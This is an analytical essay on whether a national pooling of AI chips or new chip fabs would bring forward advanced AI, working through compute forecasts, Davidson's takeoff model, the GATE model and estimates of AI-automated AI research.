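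AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, projected 100 million H100-equivalents worldwide by December 2027. That now looks plausible, since it requires the stock to roughly double in 2027 after tripling in 2025. The American share would be about 75 million, and a national project that used all of them could complete a training run of 5 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days. If the largest ordinary run grew fivefold a year from Grok 4, it would reach about 2.6 × 10^28 FLOP by then. The project's run would be almost 20 times larger and nearly two years ahead of that trend.

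Electricity forecasts imply far fewer chips. With cooling, a Blackwell chip draws about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, so 75 million H100-equivalents would need about 75 gigawatts. Epoch AI forecasts 20 to 30 gigawatts for US AI data centres in late 2027, enough to run only 20 to 30 million. Newer chips will narrow the gap but probably not close it. Either the power forecast is too low, or less than three-quarters of the chips are in the United States, or many will have to wait for electricity. With 20 to 30 million H100-equivalents, the run would be 1.4 to 2 × 10^29 FLOP, close to Berg and Ho's original answer. A range of roughly 1.5 to 5 × 10^29 FLOP covers both this result and the one for 75 million.

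### Aschenbrenner's clusters two years on

Leopold Aschenbrenner made earlier projections in "Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He estimated that the cluster that trained GPT-4 had about 10,000 H100-equivalents in 2022, and assumed that training clusters would grow about 3.2-fold (half an order of magnitude) a year from there. He also assumed that power use would stay at one kilowatt per H100-equivalent.

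| Year | Aschenbrenner's largest training cluster | Largest single site, built or forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 H100-equivalents, 100 MW, billions of dollars | Colossus 1: 100,000 H100s, about 130 MW |
| 2026 | 1 million, 1 GW, tens of billions | Colossus 2: about 1.5 million, 1.2 GW |
| 2028 | 10 million, 10 GW, hundreds of billions | Hyperion: 3.7 million. Fairwater Wisconsin: 2.3 GW |
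| 2030 | 100 million, 100 GW, over $1 trillion | Trend in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*: about 20 million, 9 GW, $200 billion |

His projections for 2024 and 2026 were accurate, and Colossus 2 is larger than he expected. The one for 2028 looks too high, because the largest site that Epoch AI forecast for January 2028 has only 3.7 million. If the record for a single site kept doubling every seven months, as it has since 2024, it would go from the 1.1 million that Epoch AI expected at Colossus 2 in July 2026 to about 12 million two years later. Epoch AI counts only sites where construction has begun, so a site started in 2027 could still raise its January 2028 forecast, but that site would have to be built very quickly to reach 10 gigawatts in 2028.

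The shortfall exists even though AI investment is higher than Aschenbrenner expected. He projected about $500 billion worldwide in 2026, and the actual rate is nearly twice that, but companies have spread the money over many sites. The 99 data centres that Epoch AI tracks have 15.7 gigawatts of server power in total, and the largest has less than a tenth of it. A government that wanted a cluster of the size Aschenbrenner projected for 2028 would therefore have to link several sites, even if it could take over any of them.

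Aschenbrenner also thought chips would be easier to find than power, because AI chips used less than 10% of TSMC's most advanced production in 2024. He was right that AI could take a larger share, but much of that room for growth is now gone. He expected that keeping up with demand until 2030 would require dozens of new fabs costing $20 billion each, plus similar expansion in memory and packaging. He called this "intense, but doable". He thought the biggest obstacle might be TSMC's reluctance to invest, as the company expected AI demand to grow by only 50% a year.

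Berg and Ho say that a data centre of the scale expected for about 2028 could train a model roughly ten times larger than Aschenbrenner had estimated. His 2028 cluster has 1,000 times the computing power of the one that trained GPT-4, which would give about 2 × 10^28 FLOP in a training run as long as GPT-4's. The difference matters less than it seems because Berg and Ho count nearly all the chips in the country, while Aschenbrenner counted one cluster.

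### Why larger projects take longer

In a separate analysis from 2025, Epoch AI argued that growth in compute would slow because larger investments have longer lead times. A company can rent a few thousand chips within days, but to keep expanding it eventually needs new data centres, then new power stations and chip factories.

| Company's investment in compute | Main constraint | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
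| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a fab | About 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new fab | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. Investors add to the delay because they prefer to see what one stage of spending earns before they pay for the next. In mid-2025 OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay that until about 2035.

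A simple calculation gives a similar delay. Each 2.2-fold step is about a third of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so it adds about four months to the lead time. The first step takes four months longer than it used to, the second eight months longer and the third twelve, and after five steps the delays add up to 60 months. Epoch AI also considered it plausible that a tenfold increase adds only four months, in which case the total delay would be less than two years.

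The slowdown had not appeared by late 2026. Epoch AI's *Publications* puts growth in compute spending at threefold a year for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. It avoided some of the lead time by renting data centres that others had already built, including Colossus 1. There will be less to rent as the leading companies use more of the available compute.

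A government could remove the part of the delay that comes from investors' caution by committing to several stages at once, without waiting to see whether the first made money. Epoch AI accepts that an "AI Manhattan Project" might shorten lead times, but doubts that anyone could shorten them enough to prevent a slowdown altogether.

Lead times also mean that Berg and Ho's project could meet its date only by taking chips that existing fabs would otherwise have made for companies. It would spend $732 billion in three years, well above the level at which Epoch AI expects a company to need new fabs. New fabs would take four to five years, and Berg and Ho allow only two and a half.

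### Trial runs, prices and war

Even with all the chips in place, a project could not go straight to a training run 400 times the size of Grok 4's. Developers first test their methods in smaller runs, because a design that works at one scale can fail at a larger one. Berg and Ho think this may partly explain why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer to train and needed far more human effort than expected.

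On the project's full set of chips, a trial a tenth the size of a 100-day run would take 10 days, and one a hundredth the size would take one day. Most of the delay would come between runs, while engineers worked out what had gone wrong and changed the design. Some faults would appear only when millions of chips were working together, so the engineers could not find them all in advance. If this work took six months after the chips were ready, a 15-month lead would shrink to nine months.

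Berg and Ho's figures also don't account for the rise in chip prices that government buying on this scale would cause, or for the risk of a war over Taiwan. They add, however, that a war could also make the government try harder.

In mid-2025 most of the 27 million chips in the estimate did not exist yet, so losing Taiwan's fabs in a war would have ruined the plan. By late 2026 American data centres probably had about that many chips. A government that lost its supply now could still attempt a training run of the estimated size if it could link the chips it already had, but it would have few replacements for those that failed.

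## How a jump in compute shifts takeoff timelines

By the end of 2027, a government that pooled its country's chips might manage a training run almost 20 times larger than any company's. How much sooner this would lead to very capable AI depends partly on how quickly companies would have added chips and improved their algorithms anyway. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), sets out the main formal model for estimating this.

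Davidson estimates the length of takeoff, which he defines as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. He weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. AI could "readily" automate a task if organisations could profitably hand it over within a year of making that a priority, and if there were enough chips to replace everyone doing it. AI at the 20% milestone would be worth about $10 trillion a year to the world economy if companies used it wherever it was profitable. Davidson admits that 20% is a fairly arbitrary starting point, but it can serve as a warning because by then few people could doubt how powerful AI was becoming.

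### Effective compute and the gap to cross

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If better algorithms let a developer train an equally good model with a tenth of the arithmetic, each FLOP counts as ten. Davidson measures effective compute relative to 2020 algorithms.

The effective FLOP gap is the ratio between the effective compute needed to train AI that can perform all cognitive tasks and the amount needed for 20% of them. Davidson's best guess is 4 orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times as much, but he considers anything from 1 to 8 plausible.

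The evidence for these figures is weak and inconsistent. GPT-3 used roughly 300 times as much effective compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which suggests about 5 OOMs. A comparison with human brains suggests a smaller gap. People with 10% larger brains score about five IQ points higher on average, so a brain ten times larger might add around 120 points, though Davidson calls this a heroic extrapolation. An AI model ten times larger needs about 100 times as much training compute, so the gap would be about 2 OOMs.

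The brain comparison probably makes the gap look too small, because AI's abilities are much more uneven than a person's. Software that remembers everything and never tires could take over a fifth of all tasks long before it could do the rest. But companies may find it awkward to hand over only part of a job. They might have to wait until AI can do nearly all of it, in which case the 20% milestone would come shortly before the 100% one.

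A project with ten times the compute would immediately cross a gap of one order of magnitude, but only an eighth of a gap of eight orders of magnitude.

### How quickly the gap closes

Davidson breaks the effective compute in the largest training run into three factors:

effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the run

Because the factors multiply, their growth rates add up:

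g(effective compute) = g(software) + g(FLOP per dollar) + g(spending)

He then splits spending into the world's production of chips and the share of those chips that the largest run uses. His estimates cover the period after "wake-up", when governments and investors realise how much AI could be worth. The percentages in the table are continuous growth rates, and dividing them by 230% converts them to OOMs.

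| Component | Growth rate | Multiple per year | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency | 31% | 1.4 | 0.13 |
| FLOP per dollar, at first | 25% | 1.3 | 0.11 |
| World chip production | 22% | 1.2 | 0.10 |
| Share of chips in the largest run | 75% | 2.1 | 0.33 |
| Total | 153% | 4.6 | about 0.7 |

Davidson thinks the share can rise only until the largest run uses about 10% of the computation that all the world's chips could do in a year, for example 30% of the chips for four months. After that, effective compute would grow by only about 0.4 OOMs a year. This is slightly more than the sum of the other three rows, because he expects research spending to speed up hardware progress gradually.

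In his toy model, a rising share covers 1 OOM of the 4-OOM gap. The other factors must cover the remaining 3 OOMs at 0.4 OOMs a year, so takeoff lasts about 8 years. His full model adds more bottlenecks, which lengthen takeoff to about 12 years. But it also lets AI do part of the research and enlarge the economy, which shortens takeoff to 5 years.

Davidson also ran 10,000 Monte Carlo simulations, drawing inputs at random from plausible ranges. The median takeoff was 2.9 years, with a 10th percentile of 0.8 years and a 90th percentile of 12.5 years, although his text also gives the 90th percentile as about 11. The median was shorter than the takeoff in his best-guess run, partly because the typical gap in the simulations was 3.3 OOMs. After allowing for what the model leaves out, he put his own 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles at 0.3, 3 and 20 years.

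Takeoffs of less than a year came mostly from simulations with a small gap and plenty of room to raise the share of chips in the largest run. A government that pooled chips would have the greatest effect under the same conditions.

### Where a mobilisation enters the model

A government could directly change the quantities in two rows of the table. Consolidation would raise the share of chips used in the largest run, while diversion and expansion would raise chip production. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* describes a case very close to a mobilisation, in which one large buyer makes a deal with TSMC or Nvidia for most of a year's output. The buyer then does a training run 100 times larger than any before, enough to cross a gap of 2 OOMs.

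Davidson's estimate of 22% annual growth in chip production already assumes that the world is trying very hard to increase it. He based the estimate partly on munitions output in the Second World War, which mostly grew by 20% to 45% a year in the countries he examined. He also considered TSMC's revenue, which had grown by 14% to 29% a year, and the time it takes to build a fab, which suggested growth of 14% to 35%. He wrote that growth above 40% would surprise him.

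The model does not represent a government programme separately. Davidson's wake-up covers governments, technology companies and armed forces together, so part of his 3-year median may already come from something like a mobilisation. To isolate that effect, an analyst would have to run the model with and without a mobilisation and compare the dates.

### Which inputs newer data have overtaken

Most of Davidson's inputs date from 2022. He expected "wake-up", when AI investment starts to rise rapidly, to come when AI could do about 6% of cognitive tasks. Wake-up may already have begun, since AI investment rose from tens of billions of dollars a year when he wrote to nearly $1 trillion in 2026.

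| Input | Davidson's figure | Evidence from 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known training run | 3 × 10^24 FLOP in 2022 | 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) |
| Growth of the world's computing power | 1.6-fold a year after wake-up | AI compute tripled in 2025 |
| Growth in the largest run's share | 2.1-fold a year after wake-up | About 1.7-fold a year |
| Room left to raise that share | 3 to 4 OOMs in 2022, 1 to 2 by 2030 | A little under 2 OOMs |

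Davidson's clearest miss was his estimate of how fast computing power would grow. The comparison with actual growth is imperfect, because some of that growth came from diverting factories from other chips, while he was estimating how fast the world could make more chips overall. His estimate of how much further the share could rise has held up well.

The physical compute used in the largest runs grows fivefold a year, or 0.7 OOMs, which alone matches Davidson's total for all the factors combined. Davidson assumed that software efficiency would double every 2.2 years after wake-up, but he noted that most measurements in particular fields gave 1 to 2 years. Doubling every year would add 0.3 OOMs to the growth in physical compute, so effective compute would grow by about 1 OOM a year. A gap of 4 OOMs would then take about four years to cross instead of eight, even if AI didn't help with research.

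Davidson's compute requirements are harder to check, since he knew of no straightforward way to measure how many tasks AI could take over. His best guess was that, with 2020 algorithms, it would take 10^32 FLOP to train AI able to do 20% of tasks and 10^36 to train AI able to do all of them. If software efficiency has doubled every year since 2020, Grok 4's training run was equivalent to about 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, nearly 4 orders of magnitude short of the first milestone. When he ran simulations with a much lower median requirement for AI able to do all tasks, about 10^31 FLOP, the median takeoff fell to 1.7 years.

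### The time saved by a one-off gain

Suppose effective compute grows by g OOMs a year and has to rise by D OOMs to reach a target. The wait is D/g years. If a project multiplies its compute by M at the start, it has already covered log10(M) of those OOMs, so it waits (D − log10(M))/g years. The difference is:

time saved = log10(M) ÷ g

The distance to the target cancels out, so the answer is the same whether the target is 2 or 8 orders of magnitude away, as long as that distance is larger than the gain.

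| Gain in compute | 0.4 OOMs a year | 0.7 OOMs a year | 1 OOM a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| M = 5 | 21 months | 12 months | 8 months |
| M = 25 | 42 months | 24 months | 17 months |

The first two rates are Davidson's, and the third is the newer estimate. Pooling all American chips at the end of 2025 would have given OpenAI about a fivefold gain. A 25-fold gain would also require putting a much larger share of the chips into one training run. The 25-fold gain takes five times as much compute as the fivefold gain but saves only twice as much time.

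The faster AI is already improving, the less time a given number of extra chips saves. Measuring a lead by physical compute alone therefore overstates it. For example, a training run almost 20 times larger than any company's would have a lead of nearly two years by that measure. If software efficiency doubled every year, companies would need fewer chips to match the run, and the lead would shrink to about 16 months.

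Small gains in compute save little time. Diverting a quarter of consumer chip production might yield a sixth more AI chips, which would save less than a month at 1 OOM a year. A fivefold gain saves eight months, but six months of trial runs on the pooled chips would use up most of that.

### A one-off step or faster growth

The formula assumes that, after the gain, the project's compute grows as fast as companies' compute would have grown otherwise. This probably would not hold under consolidation, because a project that already has all the chips can grow only as fast as the total supply, while a company can also grow by increasing its share.

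For example, suppose pooling gives a project five times the leading company's compute, and neither can ever get a larger share of the world's AI compute than the project has at that point. Suppose also that the world's stock of AI compute triples every year and software efficiency doubles. The project's effective compute then grows by about 0.8 OOMs a year. Without a project, the leading company's effective compute would have grown by 1 OOM a year until the company reached the same share, a little over three years later.

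| Distance to the target | Without the project | With the project | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM | 12 months | 5 months | 7 months |
| 2 OOMs | 24 months | 20 months | 4 months |
| 3 OOMs | 36 months | 35 months | Under 1 month |
| 4 OOMs | 51 months | 51 months | None |

The project saves time only on fairly close targets, because by the time effective compute has risen by 4 orders of magnitude, the leading company would have acquired the same share of chips through the market. In Davidson's toy model, too, takeoff lasts about 8 years however quickly the share of chips rises, as long as the share reaches its limit before takeoff ends.

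The lead would last longer if companies gained share more slowly. If OpenAI's compute and the world's kept growing at their 2025 rates, OpenAI's share would take five to six years to rise fivefold. If competition kept the chips permanently divided among several companies, the project would keep its whole lead, and the simple formula would hold.

A lasting rise in the growth rate, by contrast, saves more time the further away the target is. If growth rises from g to g + h OOMs a year, a target D OOMs away arrives D/g − D/(g + h) years sooner. New fabs could have this effect, but they take years to build. Suppose they raise growth from 0.8 to 0.9 OOMs a year, starting in the fifth year. The stock of AI compute would then grow 3.8-fold a year instead of 3-fold. A target 4 OOMs away would arrive only about a month sooner, and one 8 OOMs away eight months sooner.

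The right kind of mobilisation therefore depends on how far away the goal is. If a proof of concept showed that the goal was 1 or 2 orders of magnitude away, pooling chips would help most, and new fabs would open too late. If the goal were 8 orders of magnitude away, new fabs would be worth more than pooling, which the market would eventually have done anyway.

### The endpoint and the time after the warning

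A mobilisation can bring the endpoint nearer, shorten the time between the warning point and the endpoint, or both. The result depends mainly on when the extra compute arrives and whether the market would have caught up.

| Change compared with no mobilisation | Warning point | Endpoint | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting one-off gain before the warning | Sooner | Sooner by the same amount | Unchanged |
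| Gain before the warning, but the market catches up before the endpoint | Sooner | Unchanged | Longer |
| Lasting one-off gain after the warning | Unchanged | Sooner | Shorter |
| Gain after the warning, but the market catches up before the endpoint | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Faster growth from before the warning | Sooner | Sooner by more | Shorter |
| Chips held back until the warning, then used all at once | Later | Unchanged | Shorter |

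If the proof of concept comes at about the 20% milestone, a government that waits for it is most likely to be in the third or fourth row. With a gap of 4 OOMs and growth of 1 OOM a year, the endpoint would normally come four years after the warning. A lasting 25-fold gain soon after the warning would cut that to about two years and seven months. If the gap were only 1.4 OOMs, the same gain would cover all of it, and the only delay would be the time needed to assemble the chips and train the model.

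The last row is the only one where the time between the two points shrinks without the endpoint coming sooner. This could happen if companies or a government deliberately kept training runs small, then stopped limiting them when the warning came. People would then have less time to respond to a capable but still limited system.

Davidson also concludes that scaling up training runs early would prevent a very sudden takeoff, because little room for a jump in compute would be left by the 20% milestone. He calls this conclusion counter-intuitive, and he does not recommend early scaling, since larger runs might also trigger the wake-up sooner and bring the endpoint forward by many years. Private spending since 2023 has already used up some of the room, so a government that acted now would add a smaller jump than it could have in 2022.

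### What the model leaves out

All of these calculations assume that capability rises with effective compute. Davidson's framework assumes that researchers could have reached the endpoint with 2020 algorithms and enough chips. If the endpoint instead depends on a discovery that larger training runs do not make easier, a government could spend a great deal on mobilisation and save no time.

Chips might also help, but less than the model assumes. Suppose multiplying the chips by ten raised effective compute only about threefold. A 25-fold gain in chips would then raise effective compute fivefold, but companies' own progress would also slow, from 1 to 0.65 OOMs a year. Everyone would reach the endpoint later, but the project would still save about 13 months, down from 17.

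Capability could also jump suddenly near human level, and Davidson puts the chance of a jump equal to more than ten years of earlier progress at about 6%. Extra compute would bring such a jump forward only if the jump came from scale rather than from a new idea.

The model also leaves out data. Under the scaling rule Davidson uses, developers divide extra compute equally between a larger AI model and more training data, so a run with 25 times the compute needs about five times the data. A project that could not find or produce that much would lose part of its gain. Davidson accepts that data could slow takeoff, though data could also speed it up if developers could obtain it quickly.

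A project short of data could use its chips to run a trained model for longer on each problem. Davidson suggests that running a model 100 times longer might make up for a training run ten times too small. At that rate, 25 times the compute would have the same effect as a training run five times larger, so the project would save about 8 months instead of 17.

Davidson's milestones describe what AI could do, and companies may take years to put it to use. He lengthened his takeoff estimates by roughly 30% to allow for such delays. He expects shorter delays in AI research and chip production, because these industries face less regulation and do not have to win over customers. A fixed delay would not change how many months a mobilisation saved, since it would postpone the results equally with or without one. The delay would matter less to a government that wanted the system for its own use than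 to one hoping for economic growth.

### Investment as a choice in the GATE model

Davidson assumes how fast investment will grow and admits that this part of his model is crude. Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, 2025) calculates investment growth instead. A single imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary capital and AI to maximise the value of people's consumption over time. AI investment buys more effective compute, which automates more tasks and raises output, so the planner can then invest more. Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed the paper, thought it was better than Davidson's model at showing how AI earnings could pay for new fabs.

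GATE also includes the extra cost of expanding quickly. If x is the rate at which new chips are added relative to the existing stock, multiplied by the time the industry needs to adjust, the cost of each chip rises by this factor:

cost multiple = ((1 + x)^χ − 1) ÷ (χx)

The exponent χ (chi) sets how steeply costs rise. This example uses an adjustment time of one year and χ = 2, both chosen only for illustration. Adding twice the existing stock in a year, as the world did in 2025, doubles the cost of each chip. Adding four times the stock triples it, so a government that wanted to double 2025's additions would have to triple total spending. With χ = 3, it would have to spend nearly five times as much. Ben Golub, another reviewer, called the assumptions about adjustment costs controversial but thought writing them down gave researchers something definite to argue about.

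GATE cannot show the effect of consolidation, because it treats all the world's training compute as one continuous training run, with every chip already under the planner's control. It is more useful for studying diversion and expansion, where the cost of rapid growth matters most.

An optional part of GATE comes close to modelling the effect of a proof of concept. In the basic version, the planner knows how capability will respond to compute, so a demonstration would reveal nothing new. With the option switched on, investors are unsure of this response, which may lead them to invest less. They update their beliefs as they see results, so a convincing demonstration could raise spending. Another option covers investors who ignore how their research benefits everyone else, a problem often used to argue for public funding.

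Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that GATE produces surges in economic growth more easily than they expected and supports much larger AI investments. If private investors came to agree that such investments were worthwhile, their spending would rise without a government programme, and a mobilisation would add less. But a planner who considers the whole world's consumption can justify investments that no company could recover from its own customers. Epoch AI considers GATE's numbers much less reliable than its general patterns and does not present the results as its own forecasts.

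## Extra compute once AI can do AI research

If the breakthrough is an AI that can do AI research, a government could use extra chips to run more copies of it. The copies would also need chips for experiments, because they would test many of their ideas by training other models. The benefit of a mobilisation would depend on how fast the copies could improve AI software using the chips that already existed.

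### How many AI researchers the chips could run

The number of copies comes from one division:

copies = FLOP/s available for inference ÷ FLOP/s that one copy needs

Suppose an AI researcher uses 200 billion parameters for each token, at two operations per parameter, and generates 100 tokens a second. One copy then needs 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s. If an H100 achieves 20% of its 8-bit peak during inference, it delivers about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, enough for ten copies. A developer with 2 million H100-equivalents that sets aside a tenth of them for this work could run 2 million copies around the clock.

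Pooling all American AI chips at the end of 2025 would have given OpenAI roughly five times as much computing power. An increase of that size would raise the number of AI researchers the project could run to 10 million. If the project also stopped serving customers and gave half its chips to the AI researchers, it could run 50 million. These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, because nobody knows how large such a model would be or how many tokens it would need to solve a research problem. Pooling would still increase the number fivefold.

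Better software also increases the number of copies the developer can run. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses a version of the formula that multiplies inference compute by the quality of the algorithms. If the compute needed per copy fell by two-thirds a year, the developer would reach 10 million copies on its original chips in about 18 months.

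A hardware overhang exists when enough chips are already installed to run a very large number of copies of an AI as soon as it is ready. Training a model takes so much computation that the same chips can afterwards run many copies of it at once. Chips that could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in 100 days, at 40% of their peak performance, could run about 720,000 of the copies in the example at 20% of peak. Pooling would let one programme use the whole country's overhang within months, while a new fab would take years to add to it. The overhang would also be larger if the breakthrough came later, since the number of installed chips triples each year at the 2025 growth rate.

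### Whether researchers can replace experiments

Researchers disagree about what millions of copies of an AI could achieve without more chips for experiments. If the copies could make up for running few experiments by choosing and designing them better, software might improve very quickly on existing hardware, and a mobilisation would add little. If progress depended on running more experiments, the supply of chips would limit how fast software improved.

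Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. When it is above 1, enough of one input can make up for a lack of the other, but when it is below 1, the scarce input eventually limits output, however much there is of the other.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years, and the companies used more of it per employee. In the simpler of two specifications, the elasticity is 2.58, so labour and compute replace each other easily.

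The other specification accounts for the growing size of AI models. It divides a company's research compute by its training compute to count how many experiments the company can run at close to the size of its largest model. By this measure, the cost of an experiment has risen faster than wages. The estimated elasticity falls to −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, adding researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

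The data are too limited to show which specification is right. There are 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute on experiments that year as on final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would matter little, but Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time.

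The second specification also implies a tradeoff for a government. If a project had five times the chips and trained models five times as large, it could run no more experiments near the size of its largest model than before. To run five times as many, it would have to keep its models at their old size for a while.

### How high the ceiling might be

When the elasticity is below 1, there is a maximum pace that software progress can reach on a fixed number of chips, even with unlimited AI researchers. Tom Davidson, who built the takeoff model, works out this ceiling in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a note for a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. If labour and compute start with equal weight and σ is the elasticity, the formula is:

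maximum pace = 2^(σ ÷ (1 − σ)) × today's pace

The ceiling is proportional to the number of chips, so five times the chips would raise it fivefold.

| Elasticity (σ) | Maximum pace on existing chips | Maximum pace on five times the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2× | 10× |
| 0.71 | 6× | 28× |
| 0.83 | 32× | 160× |
| 0.87 | 102× | 510× |
| 1 or more | No ceiling | No ceiling |

Epoch AI argued that the ceiling could be low, because studies of American manufacturing put the elasticity between labour and capital at about 0.7. Davidson thinks AI research is more flexible than manufacturing, because researchers can run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early and make each one more efficient. He finds it implausible that unlimited brilliant researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold. The manufacturing studies also measure the effect of adding workers, while AI researchers could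 also become smarter and faster. Most of the studies cover roughly twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas millions of AI researchers would change it by several orders of magnitude.

A sceptic could reply that only experiments near the size of the largest model matter, and that better algorithms do not let companies run more of those. Davidson answers that the number of such experiments the world has enough compute to run has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips. If these experiments were essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it has. This is good evidence that companies can learn a lot from smaller experiments, though it comes from a period when total research compute was growing fast.

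Davidson thinks the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1, in which case a shortage of chips would hardly slow the early stages. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could rise by at least five orders of magnitude within a year without more hardware. But according to a forum summary of Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), compute bottlenecks could cut the returns to software research by about two-thirds, below the level needed for progress to sustain itself. Ho and Whitfill propose giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets, which would be a much better test than the companies' past spending.

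A shortage of chips could also hold back progress at a later stage, because some algorithms are useful only in very large training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites estimates that training algorithms have improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. AI researchers might therefore find excellent algorithms that nobody has enough chips to use. A government that had already pooled its chips could use them at once.

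### Whether the loop sustains itself

Better AI can do more research, which leads to better AI. If this loop is strong enough, progress keeps accelerating even with the same number of chips and human researchers. This is called a software intelligence explosion. But ideas get harder to find, so each improvement takes more research than the one before. Eth and Davidson, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), argued from past data that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome this.

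Cunningham and eight other economists tried to measure how strong the loop is now, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. On their figures, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the score by about 4.5 points, and research effort would then have to double to sustain the same rate of progress. That is roughly 15% more research effort for each point.

The actual gain seems to be smaller. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable benefit. In 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, so doubling efficiency would raise research effort by a little under half. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high and conclude that the loop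 does not yet sustain itself. They also expect the gain per point to rise as AI takes over more of the work, so the loop could soon become self-sustaining.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) distinguishes AI's capability, the share of research tasks it can do, from its efficiency, how much research it gets out of each chip. Progress has to be fast enough in both. If only efficiency improves, research is still limited by how fast humans can do the tasks that AI cannot, while capability gains alone leave the same chips to cover more and more tasks.

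Tadepalli estimates separate returns for capability and efficiency. A return has to be above 1 for progress to keep accelerating. The estimate is 3.45 for capability, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. A software intelligence explosion occurs in 49% of simulations that draw from these ranges. The most uncertain input is the rate of efficiency progress, for which published estimates differ by a factor of ten.

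A state can do little to change these returns by adding chips. They depend on how strongly research responds to better AI and how quickly ideas run out, and a fivefold increase in chips changes neither. A one-off mobilisation would therefore speed up the loop but not make it self-sustaining, which would require hardware growth that kept accelerating.

A burst of progress could also be real but short. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI researchers make one of them 100 times more efficient. The total saving is only about half, because the other process uses as much compute as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" where AI can check its own work easily, for example in making existing code run faster. A government that saw one might overestimate how much progress it would bring.

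### What developers have measured

AI developers publish several measures of how much of their research AI now does, and most of them have risen quickly:

| Measure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain that Anthropic's staff report | About 4× | They are judging their own work |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | About 8× from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | More code is not the same as more progress |
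| How often Claude beats people at choosing research steps | 64% in April 2026, 50% for the 2025 models | Covers one part of research |
| Share of OpenAI's research compute that runs coding agents | Up 100-fold in six months to July 2026 | Measures use, and OpenAI gives no starting level |

The second and third rows come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, as reported by Cunningham and colleagues. An OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows that the company's median researcher spent almost nothing per day on coding agents in February 2026 and about $600 per day in late August. Most of the rise came after late July, and Willison guesses that staff had just gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. If so, one better model multiplied demand for inference within weeks, and researchers inside the companies were already competing with customers for chips.

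Outside estimates are lower. In a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. METR also tested AI agents on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each further 1% took them about 16 hours of work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that six AI models, given up to $10,000 each to improve the March 2026 version, added only a little. METR published the test in July, before GPT-6 Astra came out, and started the agents from code that people had already improved many times.

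*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI research agents to a robot that can reach only the low apples on a tree. It picks those quickly, then stops. If the comparison is accurate, five times as many agents would find the easy improvements sooner, but most of them would then have little to do until a more capable model arrived. Extra chips would be more useful for training that model.

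### Slower loops through chips and factories

AI could also speed up its own progress through the chip-technology loop, in which AI designs better chips, which then run more and better AI. This loop needs no new factories, but each improvement takes effect only once chips with the new design are made. At the growth rate of 2025, two-thirds of the chips in use at the end of a year are less than a year old. If AI made all of that year's new chips twice as fast as they would otherwise be, total computing power would reach five times its January level instead of three. A government could get the benefit sooner by giving the new designs priority in fabs and packaging plants.

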